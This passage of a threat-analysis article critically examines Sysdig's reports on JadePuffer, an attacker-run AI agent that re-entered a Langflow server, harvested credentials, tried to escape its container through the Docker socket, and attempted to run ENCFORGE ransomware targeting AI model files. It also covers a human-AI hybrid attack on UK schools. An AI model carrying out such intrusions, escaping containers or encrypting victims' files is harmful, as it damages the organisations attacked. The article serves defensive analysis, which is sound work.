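Sysdig could make its case much easier to check without naming the victim. Publishing the arrival times of all 600 payloads would show whether there were pauses, how long they lasted and whether the agent changed direction after them. Publishing the planted text and the agent's response would let other researchers judge whether a person could have reacted the same way. Sysdig may be keeping the text secret to catch other agents with it, but that reason would not apply to the times.

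## The operator's return with ENCFORGE

In the first half of July, JadePuffer returned to the first server through the same Langflow flaw. In Sysdig's report of 20 July, Clark describes the agent again searching the machine for cloud keys, database logins and other secrets. This time it also tried to log in to internal databases and caches with the credentials it found, though Clark doesn't say whether any worked. The agent then tried to install ENCFORGE, a ready-made ransomware program that encrypts files across a whole machine.

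### The link between the two attacks

ENCFORGE uses the same contact email address as the June ransom note. Clark considers this the strongest evidence that the same operator was behind both attacks. It does not depend on the internet addresses the attacks came from, which attackers can rent or share.

Sysdig had published the email address on 1 July and had the program by 15 July, so an imitator would have had up to two weeks to copy the address. But an imitator would have had little reason to use it, because victims write to that address to arrange payment and the money would go to someone else. The main exception would be a person who only wanted to mislead researchers.

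The attack on the same server slightly supports the view that the same operator returned. Another attacker could have found the server, since attackers regularly scan the internet for Langflow servers with known flaws, but Sysdig had not publicly identified it.

The shared address doesn't show who wrote ENCFORGE, or when. Clark writes that JadePuffer "matured significantly" within days. ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company, considers the individual techniques unremarkable but is struck that the operator can improve its tools on a three-week cycle. Three weeks is roughly the time between Sysdig's two reports, and neither company gives evidence that anyone wrote ENCFORGE in that period. The operator may have bought it or had a model write it.

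The operator may already have had ENCFORGE in June. The agent apparently controlled only MySQL on the database server, so it could not run a separate program there. Its use of improvised code is therefore poor evidence that the operator had nothing better.

### What ENCFORGE is built to encrypt

ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types. Clark names 22 that are common in AI work, in three groups:

- model files, which hold a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training)
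- training data
- search indexes, which let a program find stored text or images similar to a query

The program's help text explains how to add more file types, and its examples are also AI formats. One is for LoRA adapters, small files that adjust an existing model to a particular task.

Clark concludes that ENCFORGE was designed for AI systems rather than adapted from a general file encryptor, but the evidence is mixed. Whoever wrote the list of targeted file types clearly had AI in mind, though the 22 AI types are only about an eighth of the total, and Clark's other examples include Apple documents and password stores. The program also has a list of Windows software to close before it encrypts, because open files can be hard to change. That list includes Outlook, Word and OneNote, which are more typical of an office computer than of a machine that trains models. General-purpose ransomware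 with AI formats added would look much the same.

The copy Sysdig analysed was for Linux, but it contained functions that delete Windows' built-in backup copies and turn off Windows recovery tools. Clark infers that the developer builds versions for several operating systems from the same source code. A Mac version is possible but unconfirmed.

### How the key scheme works

ENCFORGE combines AES and RSA encryption. AES, which the agent also used in June, locks and unlocks data with the same key and is fast enough for large files. With RSA, data locked with the public key can be unlocked only with the private key. RSA is much slower, so ransomware commonly uses it only to protect the AES key.

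The program generates a random AES key, encrypts the files with it, and then encrypts that key with the operator's public key. Once the program discards the original AES key, only the encrypted copy is left. The victim cannot decrypt this copy without the operator's private key, and analyzing the program reveals only the public key. To restore the files, the victim would need the operator to decrypt the AES key and send it.

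Paying is therefore more likely to work than it was in June, provided the operator still has the private key and is willing to use it.

Clark is inconsistent about whether ENCFORGE makes one AES key for each run or one for each file. The difference could matter to a victim because ENCFORGE uses AES in counter mode, which encrypts a running count to produce a stream of random-looking data and combines that stream with the file. If two files had the same key and starting count, they would also have the same stream. A victim with an unencrypted copy of one file could then work out the stream and use it to recover parts of the other. A separate key or a different starting count for each file would prevent this. Clark doesn't report such a fault or say how the program chooses the starting count.

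ENCFORGE encrypts only parts of each file, which saves time because model files can be many gigabytes. Encrypting parts of a model file is usually enough to stop it from loading. Some of the contents may still be readable, but Clark does not say how much.

In the ransom note, the operator tells victims to write to the email address, promises payment instructions and a key within 48 hours, and threatens to delete the key after seven days. The note also says that each victim has a unique key, which Clark takes to mean that the operator issues keys to each victim separately. For the RSA keys, that would require a new build for every victim, because the public key is part of the program. If several victims received the same build, deleting the private key for one would leave the operator unable to decrypt the others' files.

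The note contains no price or Bitcoin address, so it avoids the problem from June, when the address probably belonged to a stranger. It also contains no threat to publish stolen data. ENCFORGE has no network functions, so it could not copy files out by itself, and Clark found no evidence that the agent did so by other means.

| | June attack | July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Short Python programs and MySQL's own encryption function | A compiled program that the operator can reuse |
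| Intended target | Settings and databases on one server | Files of about 180 types across a whole machine |
| Key | Displayed once and never saved by the code | Locked with the operator's public key |
| Recovery by paying | Unlikely | Technically possible |
| Payment address in the note | A standard example from Bitcoin's documentation | None |

### The attempt to reach the host machine

Langflow was running in a container, so the agent could not directly reach the other files on the machine. It found the Docker socket, the command channel it had looked for in June from inside MySQL. This time it could run any code in the container, so it could use the socket to escape.

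The agent first tried to download ENCFORGE from the attacker's server into the container, but the file did not arrive. The agent may have requested the wrong filename. Clark reports that the name on the server began with a dot, which the agent left out, and that the server returns "not found" when the dot is missing. However, the download tool would normally have saved that error page under the requested name, and the agent found no file. The connection may have failed, or the destination folder may not have existed.

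The agent then wrote a series of scripts that told Docker to start new containers with access to the host machine. It meant to use these containers to copy ENCFORGE to the host and run it there. Clark writes that the agent built six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds, but the accompanying table lists seven versions over five minutes and 27 seconds.

Clark sees this change of plan as a sign that an agent was at work, and writes that each version corrected a specific failure in the one before. The table lists the changes but not the failures. The first six versions came between 22 and 63 seconds apart. The last came two minutes and 24 seconds later and was the only one that would have started real encryption. The version before it only ran a trial scan. A person may have used that pause to read the scan's result and approve the encryption, but a slow scan would also explain the delay.

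An owner could have blocked this route by keeping the Docker socket out of Langflow's container. Clark notes that Langflow doesn't need it.

### Whether ENCFORGE encrypted anything

Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that the agent "ran the encryption pass" on the host. It also says that ENCFORGE "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass", but Clark was describing what a single run would do to a typical company, not what happened on this server. The claim that the agent ran the encryption is closer to Clark's account. Clark publishes the script that would have started the encryption, but not its output, and says that the agent found a working way out of the container.

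It is also unclear how the final script could have copied ENCFORGE, since it uses the same folder path where the agent had just found the program missing. Clark presents the copying as a way around the failed download, but the agent could not copy a file that had never arrived. The script specifies the source container by name, and Clark doesn't say whether this was the one running Langflow. If it was a different container, the report doesn't explain how the program got there.

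A second download may have succeeded without Clark mentioning it. The agent went from a trial scan to real encryption, which gives this some support, because an agent that had read a "file not found" message would normally fix that first. But the final script repeats the copying and the trial scan before starting encryption, so the model may have written the whole sequence without knowing whether the earlier steps had worked.

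The script's last step was to count the encrypted files on the host, so Sysdig should have a number if the script finished and returned its results, but Clark gives none. Sysdig also got its copy of ENCFORGE from the attacker's server rather than the attacked machine. This is only weak evidence that the program never reached the machine, because ENCFORGE deletes itself after running. The text of the ransom note does not show that anything was encrypted either. Sysdig's detection rule searches for a sentence from the note inside the program, so researchers could have read it there.

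On the published evidence, the agent tried to encrypt the host and probably failed. If the first server was a decoy, even a successful run may have destroyed nothing of value.

### The cost of losing a model

Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned model, one that an organisation has trained further on its own data, would cost $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and staff time. This is Sysdig's own estimate of a potential loss rather than a known loss from this attack, and the report does not show how the company calculated it.

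A backup can restore a trained model's files like any others, so Clark's claim that an organisation "can't simply restore" a model is too strong. Clark's narrower point is that a backup lacks any work done since it was made. That could be a serious loss for a model still in training. A finished model doesn't change, so an offline copy would restore it completely, and Clark recommends keeping such copies. An organisation would be worst off if it kept its only copies of the model and the training data on the same machine, because it would have to reconstruct the data before retraining.

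### Developments after July

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to have named a victim of JadePuffer or announced an arrest. Later coverage has mostly revisited Sysdig's findings. For example, Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) gives the security company NCC Group's interpretation of the June attack, including the 31-second repair of the failed login.

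The second Sysdig report contains a possible hint of other targets. The agent's final script labelled its runs "gcp_test" and "gcp_h1". Clark takes GCP to mean Google Cloud Platform and infers that the operator was tracking this machine as one of many. But the attacker's own server was also on Google Cloud, so the labels may refer to that server.

Other investigators have since described ransomware attacks by people and agents working together. Northwave's *How AI Is Changing the Ransomware Kill Chain*, published on 6 July 2026, reports evidence that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude carried out a significant part of an attack by itself, though under the attacker's control.

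The security company Bitdefender published a more detailed case in November. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group had attacked a group of schools in the UK between 10 and 19 September. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attackers reached 50 machines, encrypted 37 of them and copied about 40 financial files. Bitdefender could not determine how they first got in.

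In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Bitdefender's account of the investigation, the timing of the commands is Baciu's main reason for thinking that a person was choosing the tasks and a model was handling the retries. On 13 September, the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged after 41 seconds, made a small change 49 seconds later, and rewrote it for a different tool 47 seconds after that. A person writing the commands by hand would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small change. Over nine retries, however, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds regardless of how much had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes.

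The attackers also linked the schools' separate systems of user accounts, so that an account from one would work in another. This takes many exact steps, and one wrong detail can stop the process. Baciu suggests that such work suits a model, which can read an error and try again, but calls this an interpretation, not a finding. Coker changes the point slightly, writing that a human read the errors.

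The timestamps from JadePuffer's July intrusion allow a smaller version of the same test, with six gaps between changes. The shortest gap, 22 seconds, came before one of the largest changes, a new way of communicating with Docker. The longest came before the switch from a trial scan to real encryption. This resembles the schools case, where rewrites were quick and the move to a new task was slower, but six gaps are too few to show that a person was involved.

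Bitdefender had no access to the attackers' machine, so Baciu cannot say which model they used or whether a person was copying commands and results between the model and the schools' network. Delays of 40 to 101 seconds would have left enough time for that, but doing so in 22 seconds, with a newly written script, would have been much harder.
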